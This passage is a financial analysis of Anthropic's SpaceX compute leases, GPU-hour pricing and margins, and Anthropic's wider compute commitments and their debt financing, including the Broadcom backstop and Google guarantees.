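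The earliest exit date moved later as the lease grew. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the first of the two agreements could now end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. If the initial periods run to the last day of January and March respectively, each date would be about a month later. The delay gives SpaceX a fixed period of rent while it installs many more chips, and it lets Anthropic count on having the capacity through the winter.

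### Why a maximum is not a sum owed

Anthropic has to pay much less than the full $120.5 billion, which would be due only if SpaceX delivered all the capacity and both agreements ran for their whole terms.

If SpaceX delivers everything by December 1 and Anthropic gives notice on each agreement as soon as it can, both agreements would run from December to March and cost about $12.4 billion. One could then end in April and the other in May or June. Anthropic has published only the combined fee, so those last months could cost anywhere from very little to $9.3 billion. In total, Anthropic would pay between about $12 billion and $22 billion from December, or 10–18% of the ceiling, on top of what it had already paid.

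The ceiling may be higher than what Anthropic will pay. At $3.1 billion a month, the lease would cost $93 billion from December 2026 through May 2029. Even if Anthropic had paid the full rate every month since May 2026, the total would be about $115 billion. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that either the lease now ends later in 2029 or "up to" includes capacity that Anthropic may never buy.

Adding leases together widens the gap between their potential value and what the tenants must pay. In June, PYMNTS cited a Reuters estimate that the Anthropic and Google leases were together worth more than $70 billion if neither ended early. The two tenants were committed to paying about $13 billion, plus Google's reduced fee for the summer.

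*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the main published figures for Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are minimums, and that Anthropic can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A dollar of the SpaceX ceiling is therefore a much weaker commitment than a dollar of the Amazon minimum, though headlines often add the two together.

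### How much SpaceX had delivered by December

Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December 2026. The available evidence suggests that deliveries were well under way in the autumn but does not show that they are complete.

If Anthropic is the large customer in SpaceX's accounts, it paid an average of $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. That is more than the original $1.25 billion a month, so some of the additional capacity must have been in use by September, unless SpaceX had raised its price. The average was 54% of the $3.1 billion a month due at full delivery.

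Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100 equivalents (H100e) on November 27. Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.75 million. The 325,000 GPUs in the June version of the lease came to roughly 530,000 H100e, so at the same price per unit of compute, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.3 million. That would leave about 440,000 for SpaceXAI and the other tenants at the two sites, which seems too little given that SpaceX says it is training its own frontier models. SpaceX probably either still had many chips to install or was charging more for the new ones.

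Musk had planned to run more than a million GPUs at Colossus 2 by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网. Epoch AI's estimate equals about 580,000 GB200s, so SpaceX would have needed to add chips very quickly in December to reach Musk's target.

Musk said in November that SpaceX would have at least 13 GW in operation by the end of 2027 and that Anthropic might want another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). SpaceX had about 1 GW in June. Musk also said that Google wanted more capacity. These are a seller's forecasts, and a customer's interest does not commit it to a lease.

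### The risks of renting from a competitor

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX could take back its compute if a tenant's AI harmed humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX did not mention such a right when it summarized the agreements in its June prospectus. It has not published the contracts, which may contain a similar term, since cloud providers often reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage rules.

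If SpaceX has a separate right to act on harm, it might be able to cut Anthropic off within days, even during the initial period, whereas under the notice clause alone it cannot begin to remove Anthropic before January 2027 and must then wait another 90 days. Musk has also written that SpaceX may need the compute back at some point, which would be a more ordinary reason to give notice.

Anthropic has other reasons to be wary of the company it leases from. xAI spent months training its coding models on Claude's answers, according to a report in The Information that cited six people. 董's *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单* summarises the report. In this technique, called distillation, engineers send a model many questions and train their own model on the answers, so that it learns to imitate the original without access to its parameters.

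In January 2026 an xAI co-founder told staff that Anthropic had cut off their access to Claude. Some engineers reportedly kept using it through personal accounts until Anthropic closed those too. Two people said xAI also used Claude through another company, Blackbox AI, as late as mid-May. By then Anthropic had announced that it was renting Colossus 1. Musk has testified that xAI "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry.

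The lease barely changes the risk of distillation, because anyone with an account can collect Claude's answers. But the report is evidence that people at xAI were willing to get around Anthropic's restrictions, and SpaceX now owns machines that hold Claude's parameters, which are more valuable than its answers.

Without safeguards, a model's weights could be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which one of the 400-gigabit connections in Colossus 1 could carry in 20 seconds. Labs can make theft harder by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold a model. The limit can still leave room for the answers sent to users, which take up far less space. In a rented data centre, the landlord owns the cables and switches, so the tenant has to enforce the limit with equipment and encryption that it controls.

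Under the contracts, Anthropic and Google both keep their rights in their models and data, so either could sue SpaceX for copying them. The threat of a lawsuit would deter theft, but suing would not undo it. SpaceX also has strong reasons not to try, because it would risk losing its largest customer and other labs would be reluctant to put their models on its machines. Those risks might deter a dishonest employee less than they deter the company.

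A landlord can also learn a lot about a tenant without seeing its model. It can estimate how busy a cluster is, and at what times of day, from the cluster's power draw and network traffic. It can also tell how fast the tenant expects to grow from its requests for more capacity. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could gain insight into its business and use that insight in their own plans, as Forlini reported. SpaceX, which owns Grok, is in a similar position.

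### What 90 days' notice is worth

A notice period gives a tenant time to move its work to other clusters, and gives investors and customers some warning. But a new data centre takes far longer than 90 days to build, so the notice is long enough only if someone else already has spare chips.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic because SpaceX will be able to give notice months before much of Anthropic's planned compute exists. Anthropic has promised about $213.8 billion for compute under arrangements that can still be cancelled or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Most of this capacity will not exist when SpaceX can first give notice, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the total before October 2027. Its firmer contracts will provide some compute in 2027, but Anthropic had presumably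 planned to use that for growth.

The 90-day notice period also gives little protection against a higher price. From early 2027 SpaceX could threaten to end the agreements unless Anthropic paid more, and a lab that could not find compute elsewhere might have to accept. The notice period does not help with outages, late deliveries or stolen data either, because all of these can cause harm in less than 90 days.

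Anthropic's software can direct work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chips at different cloud companies, which Anthropic says reduces its dependence on any one supplier. The software would help Anthropic recover from the loss of one site, but if the other clusters were full, Anthropic would have to restrict its customers' use again, as it did in early 2026, or take compute from research.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. Anthropic did not name the seller, but the amount almost matches what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Short-term compute costs Anthropic significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts, so it probably made up a smaller share of the company's chips than of its spending. At $3.1 billion a month, the SpaceX leases alone would cost $9.3 billion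 a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter.

SpaceX depends on the leases too. In October it reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributed to its AI business. If it gave Anthropic notice without another tenant ready, it would lose about a third of its revenue and still have to maintain the buildings while its chips lost value. That makes a sudden eviction over a personal or political quarrel less likely, though Musk controls the company and could accept the loss.

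The right to leave favors SpaceX while accelerators are scarce, because SpaceX can probably find another tenant more easily than Anthropic can find another cluster. If supply catches up, Anthropic could use the same clause to leave or demand a lower rent, and SpaceX would have to find tenants for more than a million H100e if Anthropic left.

Anthropic may want to leave first. It says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX leases first because they are expensive and easy to end. Musk's talk of another 10 GW is evidence against an early exit, but Anthropic could want SpaceX's chips in 2027 and its own afterwards.

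## What a leased cluster costs and who gains

Google agreed to pay SpaceX almost three-quarters as much per month as Anthropic had, for a third as many chips. Newer chips explain most of the difference in price per chip. But both labs paid well above the usual cost of long-term capacity, and SpaceX probably keeps most of the rent as profit. Anthropic can still gain from the deal, because cheaper chips were often unavailable in 2026.

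### The price of a GPU-hour

A month has about 730 hours. If Anthropic's original fee had covered only the 220,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, the price would have been:

$1,250,000,000 / (220,000 × 730) = $7.78 per GPU-hour

This price is an upper limit because the fee also paid for part of Colossus 2. Using the count of 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's June prospectus lowers it to $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to $11.46 per GPU-hour.

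These prices cover different chips. Epoch AI counts a Hopper chip as one H100e and a GB200 as 2.53. Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs probably included about 200,000 Hoppers and 125,000 GB200s. SpaceX has not named Google's chips. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, guessed from the price that they were GB200s, so using that guess to judge the price is a little circular. But Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an investment newsletter's analysis of the prospectus, notes that Colossus 2 holds mainly GB200s and GB300s, and $11.46 would have been about four times the going rate for an H100. The table assumes that all of Google's chips match the GB200's speed.

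| Lease | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | H100e | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if Colossus 1 only | 220,000 | $7.78 | 251,000 | $6.83 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 terms | 325,000 | $5.27 | 516,000 | $3.32 |
| Google | 110,000 | $11.46 | 278,000 | $4.53 |

Google therefore pays more than twice as much as Anthropic did per chip, but only about a third more per unit of computing.

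When Google signed, its price was slightly above the advertised market rate. In June, CoreWeave listed four GB200s for $42 an hour, or $10.50 each, and Spheron, a smaller provider, listed them at $9.08 each. In October, when Google's full fee began, its price of $4.53 per H100e was 65% above the price of an H100 in completed transactions and 28% above the advertised price. By late November, Google's fixed price per chip was only 6% above the implied rent for a B300.

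Anthropic's premium is harder to measure because nobody publishes a market price for its mix of chips. At CoreWeave's June list price, the 125,000 GB200s would account for $958 million of the monthly fee, and the Hoppers would cost $2.00 an hour each, which is no premium. At the $4.08 an hour that Blackwell chips fetched on the spot market in early April, the GB200s would account for only $372 million, and each Hopper would cost $6.01 an hour.

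List prices probably overstate what large customers pay. One reader of Robonomics objected that CoreWeave earns less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt, far less than it would if it rented out GB200s at $9–10 an hour. Older contracts at lower prices probably explain the difference.

The leases look expensive by the same measure, revenue per gigawatt. Using Epoch AI's figures for the power each chip draws, Anthropic's original lease cost about $27 billion a year per gigawatt and Google's about $48 billion. Amodei estimated $10–15 billion for the industry. If his estimate counted power for cooling, the gap narrows by about a quarter but remains large.

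### What the extra money buys

The most obvious reason to pay more is faster delivery. Even Google, which waited until the autumn for its full cluster, got it much sooner than it could have built one.

The short commitment also raises the price. A cloud company with a five-year contract can spread the cost of its chips over five years of guaranteed rent. SpaceX had about six months of guaranteed rent from each of its two large tenants, so it had to charge more per month or accept the risk of idle chips.

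Having the chips at one large site also has some value. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) argued that Anthropic chose SpaceX over neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda because it could get a larger, more concentrated block of capacity. Concentration would matter a great deal for training, but Anthropic wanted the chips mainly for inference, which it could have spread over a dozen smaller sites. It was therefore probably paying more for the number of chips than for the network between them.

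Both leases include processors, memory, storage and power, but these account for little of the premium. Any cloud company has to supply a working server with its GPUs, and electricity is cheap compared with the rent. Alderson estimated that 300 megawatts of grid power in Tennessee would cost about $160 million a year, roughly 1% of Anthropic's original annual fee.

The difference between the two tenants' prices may also reflect bargaining power. Anthropic was the first large customer for an older site that SpaceX had struggled to use. SpaceX also wanted a well-known tenant before it sold shares, and it had one by June.

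### The owner's account

SpaceX has not published the cost of the chips it leases, so its profit on them can only be estimated. Robonomics quotes the fund manager ARK's figure of $29 billion per gigawatt for SpaceX. Parekh puts the usual cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including chips, buildings, power and networking.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported a much lower figure. It said an early draft of the prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, and concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. But the $2.7 million cannot include the chips and must cover little more than the building, power and cooling. A megawatt supplies about 480 GB200s, so the figure works out to about $5,600 per chip, and these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

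The next table shows the cost of one of Google's GPUs, again assuming a GB200 that draws 2,090 watts, including its share of the power used by other computing equipment. The whole purchase price is spread evenly over five years. Electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 30% added for cooling. Staff, repairs and insurance together cost 5% of the purchase price each year, which is a rough assumption.

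| Per GPU | At $29 billion per GW | At $50 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost, with share of site | $60,600 | $104,500 |
| Depreciation per hour | $1.38 | $2.39 |
| Electricity per hour | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance per hour | $0.35 | $0.60 |
| Total cost per hour | $1.89 | $3.15 |
| Google's price per hour | $11.46 | $11.46 |
| Profit per hour | $9.57 | $8.31 |

SpaceX would keep between 73% and 83% of the rent. A 10% annual return on the money invested in the chips would take another 35 to 60 cents an hour. If the chips lasted only three years, the margin would still be between 59% and 75%.

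An ordinary long-term contract is much less profitable. At $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the middle of Amodei's range, a GB200 would rent for about $2.98 an hour. The owner would earn $1.09 an hour in the lower-cost case and lose 17 cents an hour in the higher-cost case. Most of SpaceX's margin therefore comes from the shortage, and a competitor with spare chips could charge less and still make a large profit.

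SpaceX's return largely depends on how long its tenants stay. At Google's full fee, SpaceX recovers the purchase cost in about eight months in the cheaper case and 13 months in the more expensive one. If Google gives notice in January 2027 and leaves after six months at the full fee, SpaceX will have recovered 79% of the cost in the cheaper case or 45% in the more expensive one. It will still own the chips, and to break even over the remaining four and a half years it would need to rent them out at only $0.83 or $2.22 an hour, respectively. Both rates are below what Blackwell chips rented for in February 2026, before rents rose. If the chips sat idle instead, SpaceX would still have $1.4 billion to $6.3 billion of the cost to recover.

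Anthropic's original lease was less lucrative for SpaceX. By the same method, its chips would have cost at least $16 billion, and SpaceX would have received at most $7.5 billion if the lease had ended at the first opportunity.

The two leases together bring in $2.17 billion a month at the June rates. Alderson estimated that everything SpaceX had built cost about $40 billion, and calculated that the leases would cover this in 18 months. His calculation leaves out running costs, but SpaceX would also still have several hundred megawatts of chips that neither tenant was renting.

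SpaceX had already paid for the cluster, so the purchase price matters less to the decision to lease than to the profit. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, made this point in May in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), saying that with the data centre built, the only significant running costs were electricity and a small staff. He expected revenue of $3–4 billion a year, which turned out to be about a quarter of the agreed fee.

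### SpaceX's reported results

SpaceX's AI business was losing a lot of money before the leases. Its operating loss grew from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, according to *SpaceX AI Unit Posts $6.4B Loss While Mirroring Meta’s Infrastructure Strategy*, and it lost almost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's revenue from AI jumped to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, including $1.6 billion from new cloud agreements. The business still lost $1.26 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The cloud agreements represented $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The headline value of the Anthropic, Google and Reflection leases was about $82 billion, but the three tenants' minimum payments came to roughly $14 billion. SpaceX therefore appears to count as contracted sales little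 more than the payments due before a tenant could leave.

The third quarter was the first to include Anthropic's full fee for every month. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue reached $7.56 billion and SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that the AI business also made its first profit. That profit may have been small, because the division that includes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, earned $2.37 billion, which leaves about $420 million for the AI and space divisions together. If the space division lost money, the AI profit was larger than $420 million.

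These results are compatible with the high margins estimated above. Anthropic's $5.03 billion was two-thirds of AI revenue. At the original price, the same cost assumptions give SpaceX a margin of 52–71% on Anthropic's mix of chips, or $2.6–3.6 billion for the quarter. That is about enough to turn the first quarter's loss into a modest profit if the rest of the AI business, including Grok, kept losing money at a similar rate. The match is only approximate because other things also changed, notably SpaceX's purchase of Cursor.

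Profit also leaves out much of what a fast-building company is currently spending, because the company records the cost of a chip gradually, starting when the chip goes into service. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment and construction in the third quarter, more than its revenue of $14.6 billion. Live in the Future, a blog, calculated that spending in the first half of 2026 alone would add about $1.2 billion of depreciation per quarter by December. SpaceX would still have to record that depreciation if its tenants left.

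### The tenant's account

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute during 2026. By Parekh's calculation, it took in 63 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in 2025 and $1.81 in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. That was about $1.72 per dollar of compute and infrastructure expense, slightly less than in the first half, probably because the additional chips were so expensive.

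To judge the lease, Anthropic has to know how much revenue an hour on a chip brings in. It has not published its 2026 fleet size, but if it had an average of 2 million H100e in the third quarter, compared with about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, its revenue would be $3.88 per H100e-hour. If half the chips served customers and the rest did research, each H100e-hour of serving would bring in $7.76. With 3 million H100e and the same split, it would bring in about $5.20. Both serving figures are well above the $3.32 per H100e-hour that Anthropic originally paid SpaceX.

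But the last chips a lab rents are worth less than the average. During a shortage, Anthropic would first restrict the uses that bring in the least money, so extra capacity would mostly restore those. If an additional H100e-hour were worth half the average, it would bring in $2.60 to $3.90, and the lease would roughly break even before other costs.

Anthropic's third-quarter results also suggest a narrow margin. Revenue rose by $5.5 billion from the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, so costs rose by about $7 billion. Short-term compute cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Some of the other costs, such as research, should bring returns later. Customers who stay because the service is reliable will also bring in revenue in future quarters.

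If Anthropic had waited a year and been able to rent the same 516,000 H100e for $1.95 an hour, its estimated average price in 2024, it would have paid $8.8 billion a year instead of $15 billion. But it would have gone without them in the meantime and turned away customers in 2026. If each H100e brought in $5.20 an hour, waiting would have saved $15 billion in rent that year but lost $23 billion in revenue. At $2.60 an hour, the lost revenue would have been less than the rent, so waiting would have been the better choice.

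The right to leave makes the high price easier to accept. If the original lease had locked Anthropic in for three years and prices fell to $1.95 after the first year, it would have overpaid by about $12 billion over the remaining two. The actual terms let it move to cheaper capacity soon after it becomes available.

Research is harder to value because it brings in no revenue until a lab releases a better model. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If extra research chips let it release a model a month earlier and that model raised revenue by 10%, the gain would be $570 million, less than half the original monthly fee. The gain would be much larger if the earlier release won customers who stayed for years. On these numbers, though, serving customers, as Anthropic planned to do, is the safer use of a leased cluster.

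Anthropic could afford the rent. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). With that much money and too few chips, paying two or three times the usual rate for a year was a smaller risk than losing customers to OpenAI.

### When competitors should trade

A company that owns a cluster should lease it to a competitor only if

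P > V + L,

where P is the rent, V is what the company would gain from using the chips itself, and L is what it loses by making the competitor stronger. The tenant will pay no more than T, the value it gets from the chips. So there is a price that suits both only if T is greater than V + L. (This assumes that running the chips costs the same whoever uses them.)

A deal is easier if the tenant wins new customers or takes them from a third company than if it takes them from the owner. If each extra dollar the tenant earns comes from the owner's customers, L rises as fast as T and leasing creates no gain for the two to share. Grok had few business customers to lose, so most of Anthropic's extra sales must have come from elsewhere. Alderson suggested that Musk, who was in a legal fight with OpenAI, might also have wanted to put pressure on it, in which case strengthening Anthropic may have been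 an advantage for him.

SpaceX's own use of the chips brought in little. Its AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. That is at most $0.58 per H100e-hour on the 640,000 H100e it had at the end of 2025, and some of the revenue came from X and had little to do with Grok. Anthropic paid $2.74 more per H100e-hour, or about $1 billion a month across the lease. SpaceX therefore lost on the deal only if a stronger Anthropic and the loss of its own research cost SpaceX more than $1 billion a month.

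SpaceX could not have lost that much in current sales, since its whole AI business was taking in less than $300 million a month. The potential loss is in future business. If leasing the chips lowered SpaceX's chance of building a $1 trillion AI business by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $10 billion, or about ten months of the extra income. Whether the lease was a good decision depends mostly on how likely one thinks Grok was to succeed.

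The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic turned to SpaceX rather than its existing suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have far more customers who want the chips than SpaceX does, so V is high for them. According to Parekh's summary, Anthropic's draft prospectus said its large cloud partners had refused to provide all the capacity it asked for and increasingly saw it as a competitor.

Google had another reason to accept a high rent, since it owns about 6% of SpaceX, according to Robonomics. If SpaceX is worth $1.75 trillion, a 1% rise in its value adds about $1 billion to Google's stake, more than a month's rent. This doesn't prove that Google overpaid on purpose, but it makes the price a less reliable guide to market rates.

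### Retreat, surplus or share offering

Alderson called the leases a "serious retreat" from Grok's attempt to compete at the frontier and compared xAI to a property company with a lab attached. Robonomics estimated in June that Anthropic and Google were together renting about 205,000 of the 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, in addition to all of Colossus 1. This gives Alderson's view some support, because a lab that expected to lead would normally want its newest chips for itself.

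SpaceX was still training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and it bought Cursor partly to improve its own models. The short notice period is stronger evidence that it had not given up on developing them. A company that only wanted rental income would have preferred to lock its tenants in for years while rents were high, but Musk said SpaceX asked for the short term.

SpaceX included newer chips in Anthropic's expanded lease and in Reflection's, and Google's price would make little sense for older ones. This is evidence against the view that SpaceX rented out surplus chips and kept the newer ones, though that view fits the first announcement in May, which covered only Colossus 1.

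SpaceX clearly leased out the cluster partly to help it raise money from investors. It had filed confidentially for its share offering on April 1 and announced the lease five weeks later. AI took up 47% of the business-specific language in its prospectus, by Morningstar's count, but provided only 6.7% of revenue once advertising on X was excluded. Leasing to a famous customer helped to close that gap. Investors were also paying about twice as much per dollar of expected profit for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as for Boeing and Lockheed Martin, according to Roytburg, so SpaceX gained if they saw it as a cloud company. In the inequality above, a higher share price is an extra benefit to the owner, and it could have persuaded SpaceX to accept a lower rent.

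The offering explains the timing of the first lease much better than it explains the expansion. If the offering had been the only reason, the leases should have faded after June. Instead, Anthropic's maximum monthly fee rose to about two and a half times its original level by October, and SpaceX agreed to a later exit date.

That expansion is also the best evidence for a retreat. If Anthropic's additional capacity costs as much per H100e as Google's, the full lease will cover about 1.1 million H100e, roughly 60% of what Epoch AI's estimates imply for the two Colossus sites in late November. If Google's and Reflection's chips are also at those sites, SpaceXAI would have about 350,000 H100e left, little more than half of what it had at the end of 2025. It would have more if SpaceX charges Anthropic a higher rate for the new chips or has installed many more since. SpaceX can ask for some of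 the capacity back from early 2027, and would have good reason to if SpaceXAI were still trying to catch up and its new data centres weren't ready.

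## Late 2026: commitments reaching into the 2040s and who carries the risk

Anthropic can leave its SpaceX leases in 2027, but most of its other compute contracts are much harder to end. By November 10, 2026, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic bears most of the risk that its revenue will fall short, but suppliers and outside lenders have taken on some of it.

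### Minimums, ceilings and estimates

Anthropic's firmest spending commitments are to three cloud companies. In its S-1 of October 26, it disclosed that it must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. A week later it raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spread each minimum evenly over its contract and calculated a combined total of about $34 billion a year.

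If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. For example, if it had bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would owe about $21.3 billion more, subject to some adjustments, and receive no services for it. The Microsoft contract is a little more flexible, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered. That could matter soon, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

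Anthropic's other contracts are less certain, and one large purchase is only an estimate.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Minimum, but Anthropic can cancel undelivered capacity |
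| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Ceiling |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Several years | Equipment leases |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion before interest | Five-year leases | Leases, mostly not yet begun |
| Google and others | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Estimate for more TPUs, outside the $900.9 billion |

The Broadcom figure comes from Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to run its own data centres on sites that partners find, power and manage. Forlini reported that Anthropic started signing these contracts around the end of September, so few of the leases can have begun. A lease normally goes on a company's balance sheet only when the company can use what it has leased, so Anthropic's reported debts are much smaller than its commitments. Some Broadcom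 equipment may also be included under Anthropic Direct, so adding the two rows could count it twice.

Headline totals often mix these categories. Fortune published two totals on October 26. Forlini added the TPU estimate to $417 billion of signed contracts to get $542–567 billion. Kahn's total, which included chip leases, was up to $750 billion. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion a week later and $900.9 billion the week after that. Some of the increase reflects new or larger contracts, but most of it probably comes from counting more kinds of contract.

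About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion in the first year and $381 billion over the 39 months from October 2027, or about $117 billion a year. The other half is due from 2031 to 2045. One data-centre lease, for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, lasts 20 years, according to a July filing by the developer TeraWulf cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

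OpenAI is still private, so its commitments are harder to check. Parekh put them at $750 billion in September, compared with $517 billion for Anthropic at the time. OpenAI's 2025 contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave total about $610 billion, which makes the $750 billion plausible, but those contracts include ceilings and unbuilt capacity. Anthropic's total is now higher, though the two figures are two months apart and probably count different things.

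Anthropic also buys from much smaller companies. Kahn mentions deals with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, and Cape Fear Advisors notes a contract with CoreWeave reported at $6.8 billion. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, which is better known for delivering web pages and video.

These contracts matter far more to the smaller suppliers than to Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each commitment with the supplier's revenue, and puts it at about 4% for Google's parent company, 39% for Akamai and 23 times revenue for Nscale. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lost sales would barely affect Google, but Nscale might not survive. Anthropic also takes a risk, because a supplier that has to grow so much to fulfil a contract may deliver late or fail to raise the money.

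### How a supplier's promise makes a loan cheaper

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion, so it could not pay for this itself. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion that outside investors had lent for the project by August 2026. About $34.5 billion was for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centres to house them.

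For the TPUs, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend the $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for the deal. It buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. Because the company does nothing else, lenders know exactly which equipment and payments they have a claim on. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never lend much more than they could hope to recover by selling it. Epoch AI expected them to have lent about $24 billion by summer 2027.

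Lenders had little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year. Broadcom, which has a longer record and more sources of income, agreed to backstop $30 billion of the debt, which has three classes. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and profits when labs use more of them.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
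| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. The money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders until they have recovered their $30 billion, and anything left goes to the B lenders. If the sale raises less than $30 billion, Broadcom pays the shortfall, reportedly up to $29 billion. The next table shows how much each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, ignoring unpaid interest.

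| Equipment sells for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion |

As long as Broadcom can pay, the A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the equipment sells for less than $1 billion. They accept lower interest in return. The gap between the A2 and B rates is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of the backstop, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

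Broadcom's promise is most likely to cost it money at a bad time. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, used TPUs would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's GPUs, since fewer companies have software that runs on them.

Google provides similar support for the data centres. Five project companies borrowed the $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. They lease it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which leases it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

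Google's support at Lake Mariner starts only when the lease on each building begins, so it does not cover construction delays. TeraWulf has promised to pay for finishing the buildings. Lenders still charge 7.75% on the $3.2 billion they lent there, which suggests they see a fair amount of risk even with both promises.

### Loans from the companies Anthropic pays

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay some of its equipment rent to Broadcom in notes, or promises to pay later. The limit is $42 billion, and Anthropic never receives cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion payment deferred for five years would become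 $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. Even the lower rate is above what the B lenders get, so Anthropic has little reason to use the notes while it has plenty of cash.

Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, and Amazon up to $15 billion. According to Zinner, Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has always exceeded, and Amazon releases its money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Both offers are therefore easiest to draw on while the business is growing, and Anthropic could get less from Google just when it needed the money.

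These offers and Broadcom's notes add up to $77 billion, less than 9% of Anthropic's commitments. Its customers will have to pay for most of the rest.

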